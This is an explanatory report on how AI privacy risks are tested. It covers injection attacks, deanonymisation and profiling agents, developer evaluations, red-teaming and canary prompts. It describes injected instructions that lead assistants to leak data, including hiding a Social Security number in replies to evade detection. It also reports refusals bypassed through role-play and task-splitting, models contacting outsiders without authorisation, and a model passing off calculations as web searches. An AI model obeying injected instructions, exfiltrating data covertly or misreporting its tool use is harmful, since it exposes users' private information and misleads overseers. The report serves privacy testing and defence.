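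For MemJoin, Yang and colleagues used three grading models and report that at least two agreed in 100% of cases on whether an answer disclosed the full secret. With three graders and only two possible grades, at least two must always agree, so this figure is uninformative. The 99.1% agreement on a five-level disclosure scale is more informative, but they had not yet systematically checked the grades against human judgement.

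### When an attacker supplies the instructions

The user and the recipient have been honest so far, but in a prompt-injection test, the tester adds an attacker. The dental practice's reply might contain hidden instructions for the assistant to forward the lawyer's emails to another address. Security researchers have reported flaws of this general kind in real products, including Microsoft Copilot.

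The correct behavior is easy to define here, since nobody thinks the attacker should get the emails. Grading can be easy too, because the tester can plant a canary in the private files and check whether it reaches an address she controls. It is harder to find attacks as good as those a determined adversary would use.

Testers also have to check every route by which information can leave the system. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues used injected instructions to make a personal assistant hide a US Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of its replies. They recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model revealed it when asked directly. Claude also wrote the number openly in 69 of its trials, where a simple text search would have caught it. Gemini never wrote it openly, so the same search would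 have found no leaks.

Developers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a rate of 0.7% for single attempts on AgentDojo, a benchmark for injection attacks on agents, down from 11.9% for the previous version. Meta tested the model without the extra defences that a finished product might have. The report's scorecard has one rate per benchmark, so readers can't tell how many of the successful attacks would have exposed personal data. Resistance to attackers is also weak evidence of an assistant's discretion when there is no attacker. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on the previous version, had a separate section on contextual privacy, but the report on version 1.1 does not.

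### A risk that the table did not measure

Tests can also miss the risk they were meant to address. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) warns that prompt injection could make the company's web research tool give wrong answers or leak data, such as a secret access key that the user had included in a question.

The published table covers five attacks that are meant to change the final answer by making the tool write "hacked" or "access granted", name a random location, advertise a website or produce an irrelevant translation. Safety training reduced the location attack's successes from 7 in 200 attempts (3.50%) to 1 in 197 (0.51%). Across all five text attacks, successes fell from 30 in 986 attempts to 1 in 985, which is too large a drop to be chance. In the much smaller tests with images, the location attack's successes fell from 5 in 27 attempts to 1 in 38.

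These results are good evidence that the training made the model less likely to obey instructions on web pages. That matters for privacy because an attacker usually has to get the model to obey an instruction before any data can leak. But none of the five attacks was designed to obtain private data, so the 0.51% doesn't measure how often the model leaks it. A model might ignore a crude order to write "hacked" and still follow a plausible request to include the user's details in a web search.

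The real leak rate could also have been lower than the table suggests. OpenAI prevented deep research from constructing arbitrary web addresses, because an attacker could have the tool put a secret in an address, which would send the secret to the server that receives the request. This restriction could stop a leak even after the model had followed the attacker's instructions, but the results in the table don't measure its effect.

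A direct test would put a canary in the user's question, expose the tool to web pages designed to obtain it, and record everything the tool sends out, first with the restriction on and then with it off. OpenAI came closer to this later in 2025, when it tested ChatGPT agent against web pages designed to send the user's data elsewhere.

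## How do testers measure what a model can infer or assemble about a person?

The man who complained online about a ferry strike, night shifts and hospital parking published all of those details himself. The harm comes from combining them, so tests for memorised text or careless handling of an inbox would not detect it. Testers have to give a model public information about a person and measure how much more it can infer about them.

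Testers have only recently begun to measure this. Mireshghallah and Li found that only 0.2% of the privacy papers they sorted, or about three, dealt with assembling public facts about a person. The main difficulty for testers is knowing the right answer about a person without exposing that person.

### Guessing age, place or income from posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran an early test on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income and location. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the commuter lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

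There is no register of Reddit users' ages and incomes, so the researchers labelled the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for hard cases. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of. This figure measures agreement with careful readers, who may have been wrong about the writer. About a quarter of the labels were for sex, which is easy to guess. Without those labels, GPT-4 matched about 81%.

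Because people supplied the correct answers, the test could not show that a model notices more than people do. It did show that a model did the work in about 1/240 of the time people took and at about 1/100 of the cost. Deleting the obvious clues gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool removed place names, ages, employers and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

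The researchers did not hire outsiders to read the profiles, and they published 525 synthetic examples in place of the real data. They also tested whether a chatbot could coax personal details out of its users, with GPT-4 playing both roles so that no real person was deceived.

### Matching an anonymous account to a name

Deanonymisation goes further and attaches a name to an account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who openly linked to their LinkedIn pages from their profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An agent with web search then tried to identify the user, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

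The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. It identified 67% of all targets (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision).

The deleted link gives testers a reliable answer to check against, but people who link a forum account to their CV have little reason to be careful about what they post. Lermen and colleagues say that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. As a check, they split Reddit users' histories into two halves a year apart and tried to match the halves. Their best method matched about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000 candidates. This test avoids selecting people who advertise their identity, but two halves of one account are probably more alike than someone's main account and their secret account.

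When a model can search the live web, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. The researchers therefore ran a larger test without web search, matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For each profile, software picked the 100 accounts whose summaries were most similar to it, and language models then chose one, checked it and gave a confidence score.

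| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search on model-written summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same search, then a reasoning model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method is adapted from a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It is a weak baseline here because it needs structured lists of attributes, which forum posts rarely provide. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the Netflix problem itself. With the fewest clues, language-model agents identified 79.2% of people and a classical method identified 56.0%, a much smaller gap than in the forum results.

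People who write more are also easier to match. In a test on Reddit's film forums, Lermen and colleagues matched users across two sets of posts. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### When most people have no match

Every LinkedIn profile in the large test had a matching account somewhere in the pool. A man looking for his former partner's secret account doesn't know whether she has one. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

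precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have an account in the pool. TPR is the share of those targets whom the method matches correctly, and FMR is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of targets without an account in the pool whom the method matches to an account.

With a true positive rate of 50% and both error rates at 1%, precision is 98% if every target has an account. It falls to 33% if only one in 100 does, meaning that two out of three identifications are wrong.

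Lermen and colleagues estimate that on the split Reddit histories, their attack would still have about 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That would require the attack to wrongly match only about one in a million of the targets without a match. The test included about 5,000 such targets. Even if the attack wrongly matched none of them, its error rate could still be 0.06%, and at that rate nearly all its matches would be wrong when only one target in 10,000 has a match. The estimate for very rare matches is therefore much less certain than the measured results.

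### Artificial interviews about real people

The researchers did not try to unmask any genuinely pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit users, and they withheld their code. They ran the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. They judged that the agent had named nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly, but could not be certain without a list of the participants.

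In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used a model to write 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, all of whom had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where people invite questions from strangers. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The five best model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees.

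Wen and Li ran four of the models with and without web search. Search improved precision and recall for all four, but three still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without it. Some of the success therefore came from what the models had learned in training, and people with a smaller public presence would probably be harder to find.

The models' own confidence ratings would help an attacker. In six set-ups with search, keeping only the high-confidence names raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

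### Locating a photograph

Testers can check a model's guess about where a photograph was taken against the GPS coordinates the camera recorded. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 pictures in California with their own iPhones and kept the coordinates. They posed for the private scenes themselves, so no identifiable outsider appears. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (about 560 metres), the limit California law uses for "precise geolocation".

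With one guess per photograph, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a precise answer for 19.7% of the photographs and GPT-5 for 17.4%. A baseline group of 268 people without special training did so for 6.0%. An experienced investigator might have done much better.

Refusals can distort these scores. GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13% of the pictures. Its median error on those was 0.4 kilometres, the lowest of any model, so a ranking by median error would have made it look like the most dangerous. But it precisely located only 6.0% of the full set, which made it barely more successful than the untrained people.

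*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a different flaw in four of the five public photo benchmarks it checked. In one collection of street photographs, 98% of the test pictures came from accounts that had also supplied pictures for specialised location programs to train on or search. Such a program can do well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits.

When Jiang and colleagues separated the photographers, the leading specialised program's accuracy at naming the country fell from 73.6% to 46.9%. Removing the same number of pictures at random made almost no difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model that does not use the collection's reference pictures, stayed at 66.4% and rose from fourth place to first, with GPT-6.1 Sol second. The old ranking made widely available general models look less dangerous than specialised software.

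### Compiling a profile by web search

A longer search can put a woman at risk if her former partner uses it to collect the names of her employer, running club and daughter's school. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search on 30 consenting computer scientists. Its agent, IcebergExplorer, started with only a name and a workplace. It searched the web, used each new fact to write further queries, and combined the results. The researchers then checked every fact by hand.

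| Method | Facts per person | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 3.7 | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o with search | 7.6 | 70.6% | 0% |
| IcebergExplorer using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 30% |
| IcebergExplorer using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 3.3% |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | – |

The first two rows show that the facts came from the web, not the model's memory. The agent using Gemini took about 21 minutes per person, compared with 18 for the human experts, so its advantage was that it found more facts. It also produced roughly seven false statements per person, which could send a harasser to the wrong address.

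Hand-checking shows how many of the reported facts are true, but not how many the agent missed, because nobody has a complete list of the information about a person on the web. Chen and colleagues chose academics because they leave an unusually large and orderly public record, and they describe the test as a worst case. The agent would probably produce a much shorter profile of someone with a few scattered social media posts.

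### OpenAI's test for deep research

OpenAI's deep research tool can do much the same work for any subscriber. Before releasing it in February 2025, OpenAI updated its policies on personal data. Under these policies, a model should refuse to give a private person's home address even if the address is online. The company also wrote new safety training data, added a blocklist and monitored for abuse. It asked external red-teamers to look for privacy problems, among other risks. The red-teamers got around some refusals with role-play, euphemisms and deliberate misspellings, but the system card includes no separate result for privacy.

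OpenAI then scored the tool's answers to 55 hand-written prompts and 200 synthetic ones against its personal-data policies. It compared the released version with one it calls "rails free", apparently the model without the added safeguards.

| Prompts | Number | Released version | "Rails free" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 55 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic | 200 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

These scores correspond to about two failures on the hand-written prompts and four on the synthetic ones, down from about 17 and 44. The improvement is too large to be chance, but the card doesn't show how much came from training and how much from the blocklist. If the 55 hand-written prompts were a random sample of similar requests, two failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.4% to 12.5%.

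### Compliance and capability

OpenAI's test measures how often the tool follows the company's policy, while the academic tests measure how much a model can find out about a person when asked. A tool that scores 0.98 on OpenAI's test could still produce a complete profile of someone's life in the other 2% of cases.

Refusals can also become rare when an attacker splits up the task. Gemini's deep research product refused all 30 of Chen and colleagues' requests. Inside IcebergExplorer, which breaks the work into small searches and summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused one in 30. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block such attacks, because each step looks like ordinary use.

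An answer can also comply with a privacy policy after the agent's search has identified the person. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, the share of interviewees identified fell from 75.1% to 21.6% in one comparison. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it, and 58% still described details that set the person apart. A grader that checked only for a name would have passed all of these responses.

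Capability tests can mislead in the other direction and overstate the risk, because researchers instruct the model to identify people and often work around its refusals. If a man asks one question about his former partner and gives up when the tool refuses, he learns nothing, however capable the model is. A developer needs compliance tests to estimate how often such requests succeed, and capability tests to know how much harm a successful one could do. The developer could run both tests on the same consenting volunteers, first with the finished product and then with the safeguards off, and check the pages the agent opened as well as its answers.

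## What do developers test in-house?

A developer's own staff can look for privacy failures at every stage, from collecting training text to handling chat logs. They could catch Maria Keller's phone number before the model trained on it, while an outsider can only look for it afterwards. OpenAI and Google publicly describe their privacy measures but publish few figures on how well those measures work.

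| Stage | What a privacy team can check | Data and access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering text | How many personal details the filter misses, and how many copies of a record remain | The text before and after filtering, with a hand-labelled sample |
| Just before training | Nothing yet, but this is the time to plant canaries | Permission to change the training data, and a list of canaries planted and held back |
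| During training | Whether the model reproduces training text or favours the planted canaries | Saved copies of the model, token probabilities and the training text |
| After fine-tuning | Whether the model refuses improper requests, and what it reveals when it doesn't | The model before and after fine-tuning, a written policy, prompts and a grader |
| Before launch | What the assistant takes from tools and memory, and where it sends it | The full product with invented accounts, and a record of every tool call |
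| After launch | Whether deletion and opt-outs work, and whether leaks occur in real use | Logs, storage systems and the list of data approved for training |

### Filtering the training text

To test a filter, the team labels the personal details in a sample of documents by hand, then runs the filter on the same documents. The filter's recall is the share of the labeled details it masks. If the training text held ten million private phone numbers, a filter with 99% recall would leave 100,000 unmasked.

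In a paper on its privacy practice, OpenAI (2025) describes excluding websites that mainly collect personal data, removing duplicates, and masking personal details with a tool called Privacy Filter. The tool is meant to distinguish a private person's contact details from an official business address. OpenAI reports "state-of-the-art precision" for it but gives no figure. High precision means that the filter seldom masks text it should have kept. People's privacy depends on recall, the share of the details it should mask that it does mask, which the paper doesn't mention.

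Google also cleans its data and deletes duplicates before training, according to its *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations*. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation of Google's Gemma models, describes an automatic filter for certain personal and sensitive data. The trained model still memorised some text that a detection tool classed as potentially personal, but none in the most sensitive class.

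OpenAI's paper doesn't mention canaries or memorisation tests during training. It is a brief public overview, so the omission doesn't show whether OpenAI uses them.

### Memorisation in the trained model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A team can run the prefix test on several checkpoints to see when memorisation starts to rise and which sources it comes from. It can then drop those sources or repeat them less often. If the team tests only the finished model, it has to choose between costly retraining and trying to suppress the leak.

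Google has published memorisation results for several generations of its released Gemma models. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), staff ran the prefix test on each model with 50-token prefixes and continuations. They counted both exact copies and near copies, which could differ by up to 10%. Near copies were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones. Staff then checked the memorised outputs with a Google service that detects personal information, and it found none. The service ignores context and produces many false positives, so Google regards its counts as likely overestimates.

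For the previous generation, *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that 0.00026% of the memorised data contained lower-severity personal information, or about 2.6 items per million. Testers would need to examine about 1.15 million memorised outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case at that rate. Google describes the Gemma 3 sample only as "a large portion" of the training data and doesn't say how many memorised outputs it yielded. Readers therefore can't tell whether Google found no personal information in Gemma 3's memorised outputs because the model leaks less than Gemma 2 or because the test was too small.

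The method can also miss short details. If a model reproduced Maria's number but got most of the surrounding 50 tokens wrong, the output would not count as memorised, so the detection service would never examine it.

### Refusals after fine-tuning

OpenAI fine-tunes its models to refuse requests for private information, even when the information is online, and to avoid repeating training data. Chat training can hide memorised text without removing it, so a team learns more by running the same extraction test before and after this step. If leaks drop sharply but the underlying memorisation hasn't changed, only the model's refusals protect Maria's number.

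Google's safety policies for Gemma 3 forbid revealing personal details that could cause harm, such as US Social Security numbers. Staff tested whether the model followed the policies by sending it many synthetic adversarial requests, and human raters labelled the answers. The Gemma 3 report describes the overall violation rate as low but doesn't give the figure or a separate result for personal data.

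### Tools and memory before launch

Once an assistant can read email and files, staff have to test the whole product. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, proposes giving a test agent one narrow job, such as summarising a contract in one folder. Testers put invented private records in neighbouring folders that the user could open but did not include in the task. They also add misleading file names and ambiguous instructions. The agent passes only if it asks for approval before going beyond the folder, so testers need a record of everything it opened as well as its summary.

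OpenAI's simulated workplaces for GPT-6 Astra test similar behaviour. Besides the data exfiltration rate, OpenAI recorded how often models contacted outsiders without authorisation. GPT-6 Astra did so in 1.7% of cases, down from 12.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models found a message board filled with improper instructions, some of which told them to disclose private information. GPT-6 Astra never followed the instructions, while GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time.

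Such results are less informative when the developer trains and tests the model on similar material. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that both of the company's prompt-injection tests came from the same data as the training examples. The tests could show that the model had learned to resist those attacks, but not that it would resist new ones.

A chatbot's memory feature needs a separate test. In a help page from January 2026, reproduced in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT may save details without being asked but is trained not to save sensitive information unless the user requests it. A tester could mention an invented illness in passing and then check whether it appears in the stored memories. She would also have to check for indirect references to it, such as a preference for flights that avoid dialysis days.

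### Settings and logs after launch

Many promises about data concern systems that the model never interacts with. To check what happens when a user turns off the use of their chats for training, Kota's test creates matching records just before and just after the change, then follows both through exports, training datasets and deletion. A confirmation message on the screen proves little, because a copy may remain in another database. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, accused the photo app Everalbum of keeping users' pictures after they had deactivated their accounts.

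Developers can also monitor a model in use. OpenAI added automatic monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for customers. Such monitoring might catch an agent that sends a private file to a stranger, but it has to process the private material that people give the agent.

### Replaying users' conversations

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI piloted a test that it later used on GPT-5.5. The new model replaces the last reply in users' de-identified chats with an older model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that a grading model counted undesirable replies in 20 categories to forecast how often the new model would produce such replies. After the release, staff ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations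 from four model releases.

Replay gave better forecasts than deliberately hard prompts. In the 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12. The hard prompts predicted it in seven, barely better than chance. Replay's estimates of the actual rates were rougher. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's corrected forecast was 36.5 harassing replies per 100,000, and the observed rate was 63.4. Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model.

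None of the 20 categories concerned privacy. They covered forbidden content such as hate and sexual material, and misconduct such as lying about tools. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the technique as applicable to any property of a model in use, so OpenAI could add a category for exposing personal information. But the test can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a leak at exactly that rate would happen 5,000 times in a billion messages.

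### Personal data inside the tests

Replay is realistic because it uses real people's conversations, which creates its own privacy problem. OpenAI used only chats from people who allow their data to improve its models, left out Temporary Chats and business accounts, and published only aggregate figures. But a user who agrees to this can't consent for the other people he mentions, such as a sister whose miscarriage he describes. Removing her name may not be enough to protect her, since the agents in the Hacker News experiment identified two-thirds of their targets from summaries without names or links. OpenAI's public account of replay includes no estimate of how many of the conversations someone could still trace to a person.

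The precautions also make the test less useful for finding privacy failures. OpenAI had to leave out conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, so the sample contained no uploaded medical letters or bank statements. OpenAI also left out traffic from companies that build products on its models, where an assistant may handle thousands of customer records.

Synthetic records don't expose anyone's private data, but they can look artificial. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled 99% to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A model that recognises an invented inbox might handle it more carefully than a real one. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because it included no privacy tests. A model that can spot a test when asked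 also may not notice one unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of cases in tests designed to provoke scheming, but never in the coding and mathematics tests.

A third source is WildChat, a public collection of anonymised chats that users agreed to release. Forecasts made by replaying 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with OpenAI's own recent data. The chats date from 2023 and 2024, before people commonly connected assistants to their inboxes, so they are probably least useful for the newest privacy risks.

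Tools make replay even harder. A new model replaying an old task with access to live email could send a real message to the wrong person. When OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, it therefore had another model simulate the tools. That model could draw on the original session, the code files, read-only services and a database of past tool responses. With these resources, the simulation was realistic enough that a judging model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as chance. To simulate an email assistant's tools equally well, a developer might need a similar store of real inboxes, which hold the private data the test is meant to protect.

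### What OpenAI and Google publish

The table compares four published results from in-house tests. Only the Gemma 3 result is specifically about personal information.

| Model | Measure | Sample | Result | Threshold for delaying release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Personal information in memorised outputs | "A large portion" of the training data | None found | None given |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Forbidden or deceptive replies in replayed chats | Not given in the system card | For example, an estimated 0.047% of replies break the harassment policy | More checks after a "more substantial deterioration", with no number |
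| GPT-6 Astra | Data sent to the wrong place in simulated workplaces | Not given with the result | 4.3% | None given with the result |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Text replies that break any safety policy | Not given | 1.35 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash | Child safety only, values not given |

The last row comes from Google DeepMind's July model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). A fall of 1.35 points could mean that violations dropped from 2% to 0.65% or from 30% to 28.65%. The card has no separate score for privacy or memorisation, and refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) for its safety policies and approach to evaluation. Google has since issued cards for newer models, including one in October for Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind, *Model cards*).

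Developers may run privacy tests without publishing the results. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) describes measuring models against privacy benchmarks, and its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes red-teaming systems that draw on users' personal information, so Google evidently tests more than the Gemini 3.6 Flash card contains. It is more certain that the replay study didn't test for privacy failures, because OpenAI published the complete list of categories and privacy was not on it.

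Other developers' reports also vary in how they cover privacy. The closest category to privacy that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 was tracking and surveillance. Meta included a section on contextual privacy in its report on one version of Muse Spark but dropped it for a later version. Meta also published a memorisation audit of its Llama models in 2024. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* cites that audit alongside several of Google's own.

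In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Google describes a red team that works only on privacy. Google Cloud has written about a dedicated AI Red Team that looks for security weaknesses. The people who tested Gemini 3.6 Flash by hand belong to Google's Trust & Safety organisation, outside the team that developed the model. OpenAI's privacy paper mentions internal and external experts who test for privacy risks along with other harms.

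None of the four results comes with a privacy limit set before testing, and that matters more than how developers organise their teams. If a company set a maximum leak rate in advance, a launch team would find it harder to explain away a bad result. OpenAI does use some tests as gates; for example, GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it widely.

### Failures after a passed test

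Surveys of companies that use AI suggest that products often fail after passing in-house tests. The technology news site VentureBeat (2026) reported in July that half of 157 enterprises had released an agent that passed their tests and then failed a customer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) puts the figure in VentureBeat's August survey at 61% among respondents whose organisations test before release. That survey had 140 respondents, all self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members. In October, according to Kota, 42% of those who test reported that their tests had missed failures, and about half of these failures reached customers.

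If each of those respondents is counted once, the October figure for failures that reached customers is roughly 21%, about a third of August's. The August question covered the previous 12 months, so a real change of that size in two months is unlikely. Differences in the respondents or the wording probably explain most of the drop. The surveys also count every kind of failure, from wrong answers to crashes, so they can't show how often a privacy test missed a leak.

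A test in OpenAI's replay study gave false reassurance, though not about privacy. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off calculations in its browser as web searches 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest prediction errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. A privacy test could fail in the same way if, for instance, a simulated email program asked for confirmation before sending and the real one did not.

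Kota recommends recording which versions of the model, instructions, search system and policy each privacy test covered, and which changes require rerunning it. Adding an email connector would then mean retesting what the assistant tells the dentist, even if the model had not changed.

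## What do external testers test, and what have they found?

Outsiders may test a model under contract to the developer or on their own initiative as ordinary customers. OpenAI has described how it organises contracted testing but has published few privacy results from it. Independent testers can publish what they find, and in 2026 the security company Dragos reported that thieves were reading prompts at three companies that run AI models for others.

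### How OpenAI plans a contracted test

OpenAI calls each round of outside red-teaming a campaign. Ahmad and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that staff first list what they don't yet know about the model and which threat models matter. Ideally, staff also answer the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" for each area of testing. For privacy, one answer might be that a man with a paid account could obtain his former partner's new address. If the concern is a data broker instead, the campaign needs testers who can write programs to send thousands of prompts.

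Staff then choose the testers, who may be individual experts, university groups or specialist red-teaming firms. The best mix of professions, ages, locations and languages depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised areas such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading images and bias. Privacy is not among the examples for either model. A red-teaming campaign on privacy could recruit someone who advises stalking victims and knows which small details a stalker could use to find a victim's home.

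### Four levels of access

OpenAI also decides which version of the model the testers use. The table lists the four levels that Ahmad and colleagues describe, the main drawback of each, and an example of a privacy question it could help answer.

| Version | Main drawback | Example of a privacy question |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Harder to use, and unlike the finished product | Does the model repeat memorised contact details when nothing holds it back? |
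| Before release, with some safeguards | Does not show how safe the finished product will be | Does the model refuse to give a private person's home address? |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | May lack the live service's monitoring and enforcement | Does a filter catch an address that the model gives anyway? |
| The released product | Testers find problems only after users have access | What does an assistant with a connected inbox tell other people? |

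Testers can find memorised data more easily in an early version of a model, because later chat training can hide it. But a leak found at that stage may be gone by launch, and the finished product may leak in ways the early version could not, such as through a new email connector. A developer that wants to find both kinds of leak has to pay for tests of both versions.

All four levels are versions of the model or product. They don't include the training data or the service's logs, so a contracted tester would need OpenAI's help to confirm that the model had memorised a phone number.

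### Instructions and reports

OpenAI's instructions to testers can cover the model, its known limitations, its existing safeguards and the risks to focus on. In exploratory campaigns, testers can often try whatever they like. More structured campaigns can specify the topics, threat models and reporting format.

The interface also affects what testers find. Through an API, which lets programs send prompts directly, a tester can repeat one request a thousand times and count the leaks. The consumer product shows what an ordinary user would see. OpenAI has also used a feedback platform that displays several answers to the same prompt side by side, which would help a tester notice if, for example, the model refuses to give an address in three answers but gives it in the fourth.

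Testers usually record their findings in a set format, which commonly includes the prompt and answer (or the whole conversation), the type of risk, and a severity rating with reasons. A privacy report also needs to record whether the information is true, where the model got it, and whether the person it concerns had made it public.

Reporting a privacy failure can also expose personal information. If a tester extracts a stranger's address and pastes it into a report form, everyone who reads the form sees it. Ahmad and colleagues discuss controls on dangerous information, but their example is a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, not the personal details that a successful test produces.

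### From a finding to a repeatable test

After a campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they consider writing one or changing how the model should behave. They can then use the testers' prompts to start building an automated evaluation, as they did for DALL-E 3.

Outside testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies without being asked. This bears on privacy because a voice can identify a person, and a convincing copy could help a fraudster. OpenAI therefore added safeguards and built an evaluation that checks whether the model departs from its approved voices.

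Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. OpenAI followed up by testing whether one model could disguise a text and another could recover it. Encoding also matters for privacy because a filter that searches for phone numbers would miss one written in Base64.

### One broad question about privacy

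OpenAI's list of test areas has several questions each on medicine and law but only one on privacy, about producing or surfacing private information. That question doesn't prompt a tester to check whether an assistant gives the wrong recipient, such as a landlord, information that the assistant is allowed to read.

The list is only illustrative, and OpenAI wants testers to help shape the questions, so a tester with a background in privacy could add privacy questions. It is hard to judge whether testers have done so, because OpenAI's published account of the deep research campaign, for example, reports no separate result for privacy.

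Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that a red-teaming campaign covers the system at only one point in time, costs a lot and can distress people who spend their days reading harmful material. They add that early access to models can give testers an advantage in their own research or business. This could make testers reluctant to annoy the company that grants the access. The paper concludes that red-teaming needs to be paired with thresholds set by outsiders and with accountability for the risks it uncovers. Without outside thresholds, a contracted tester can report that a model gives out home addresses, but the developer decides how many disclosures are acceptable.

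### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Independent testers can examine parts of a service that tests of the model alone leave out. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test of what happens to prompts after customers send them. HD Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, which specialises in industrial security. He also created Metasploit, a well-known security testing tool (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

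A prompt often passes through several companies. Suppose a start-up runs a counselling chatbot and a user describes his marriage to it. The start-up may send his message to a router, a company that offers many models through one connection. The router passes it to an inference provider, which runs the model on its own machines or forwards the message to another company. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) cites Dragos's warning that every company along the way can see the whole prompt and response. Many customers therefore choose zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing them. Neither the user nor the start-up can directly check whether providers keep this promise.

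Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing its own web link and credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the keys worked but opened only empty accounts, which recorded everything anyone did with them. These were canaries, like the made-up strings that testers plant in training data, but they tested the service around the model instead of the model's memory. The researchers didn't need the providers' help or anyone's personal information.

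### How a single-use secret shows where the leak is

Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so the team could trace any use of it to that prompt and to the model, router and privacy setting used with it. If the team had put the same key in every prompt, a login would have shown only that someone had read one of the two million prompts.

Testers can narrow the search further by comparing routes. Suppose a tester sends 100 keys to provider A and another 100 to provider B, all through the same router. If thieves use many of the keys sent to A and none of those sent to B, the leak is probably at provider A or beyond it, since a leak at the router should have affected both groups.

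But a customer may not know the full route. Moore's team therefore also put an image link in its requests, so that any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. The team then sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps the next company's error message in its own, so the layers show the order of the chain. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

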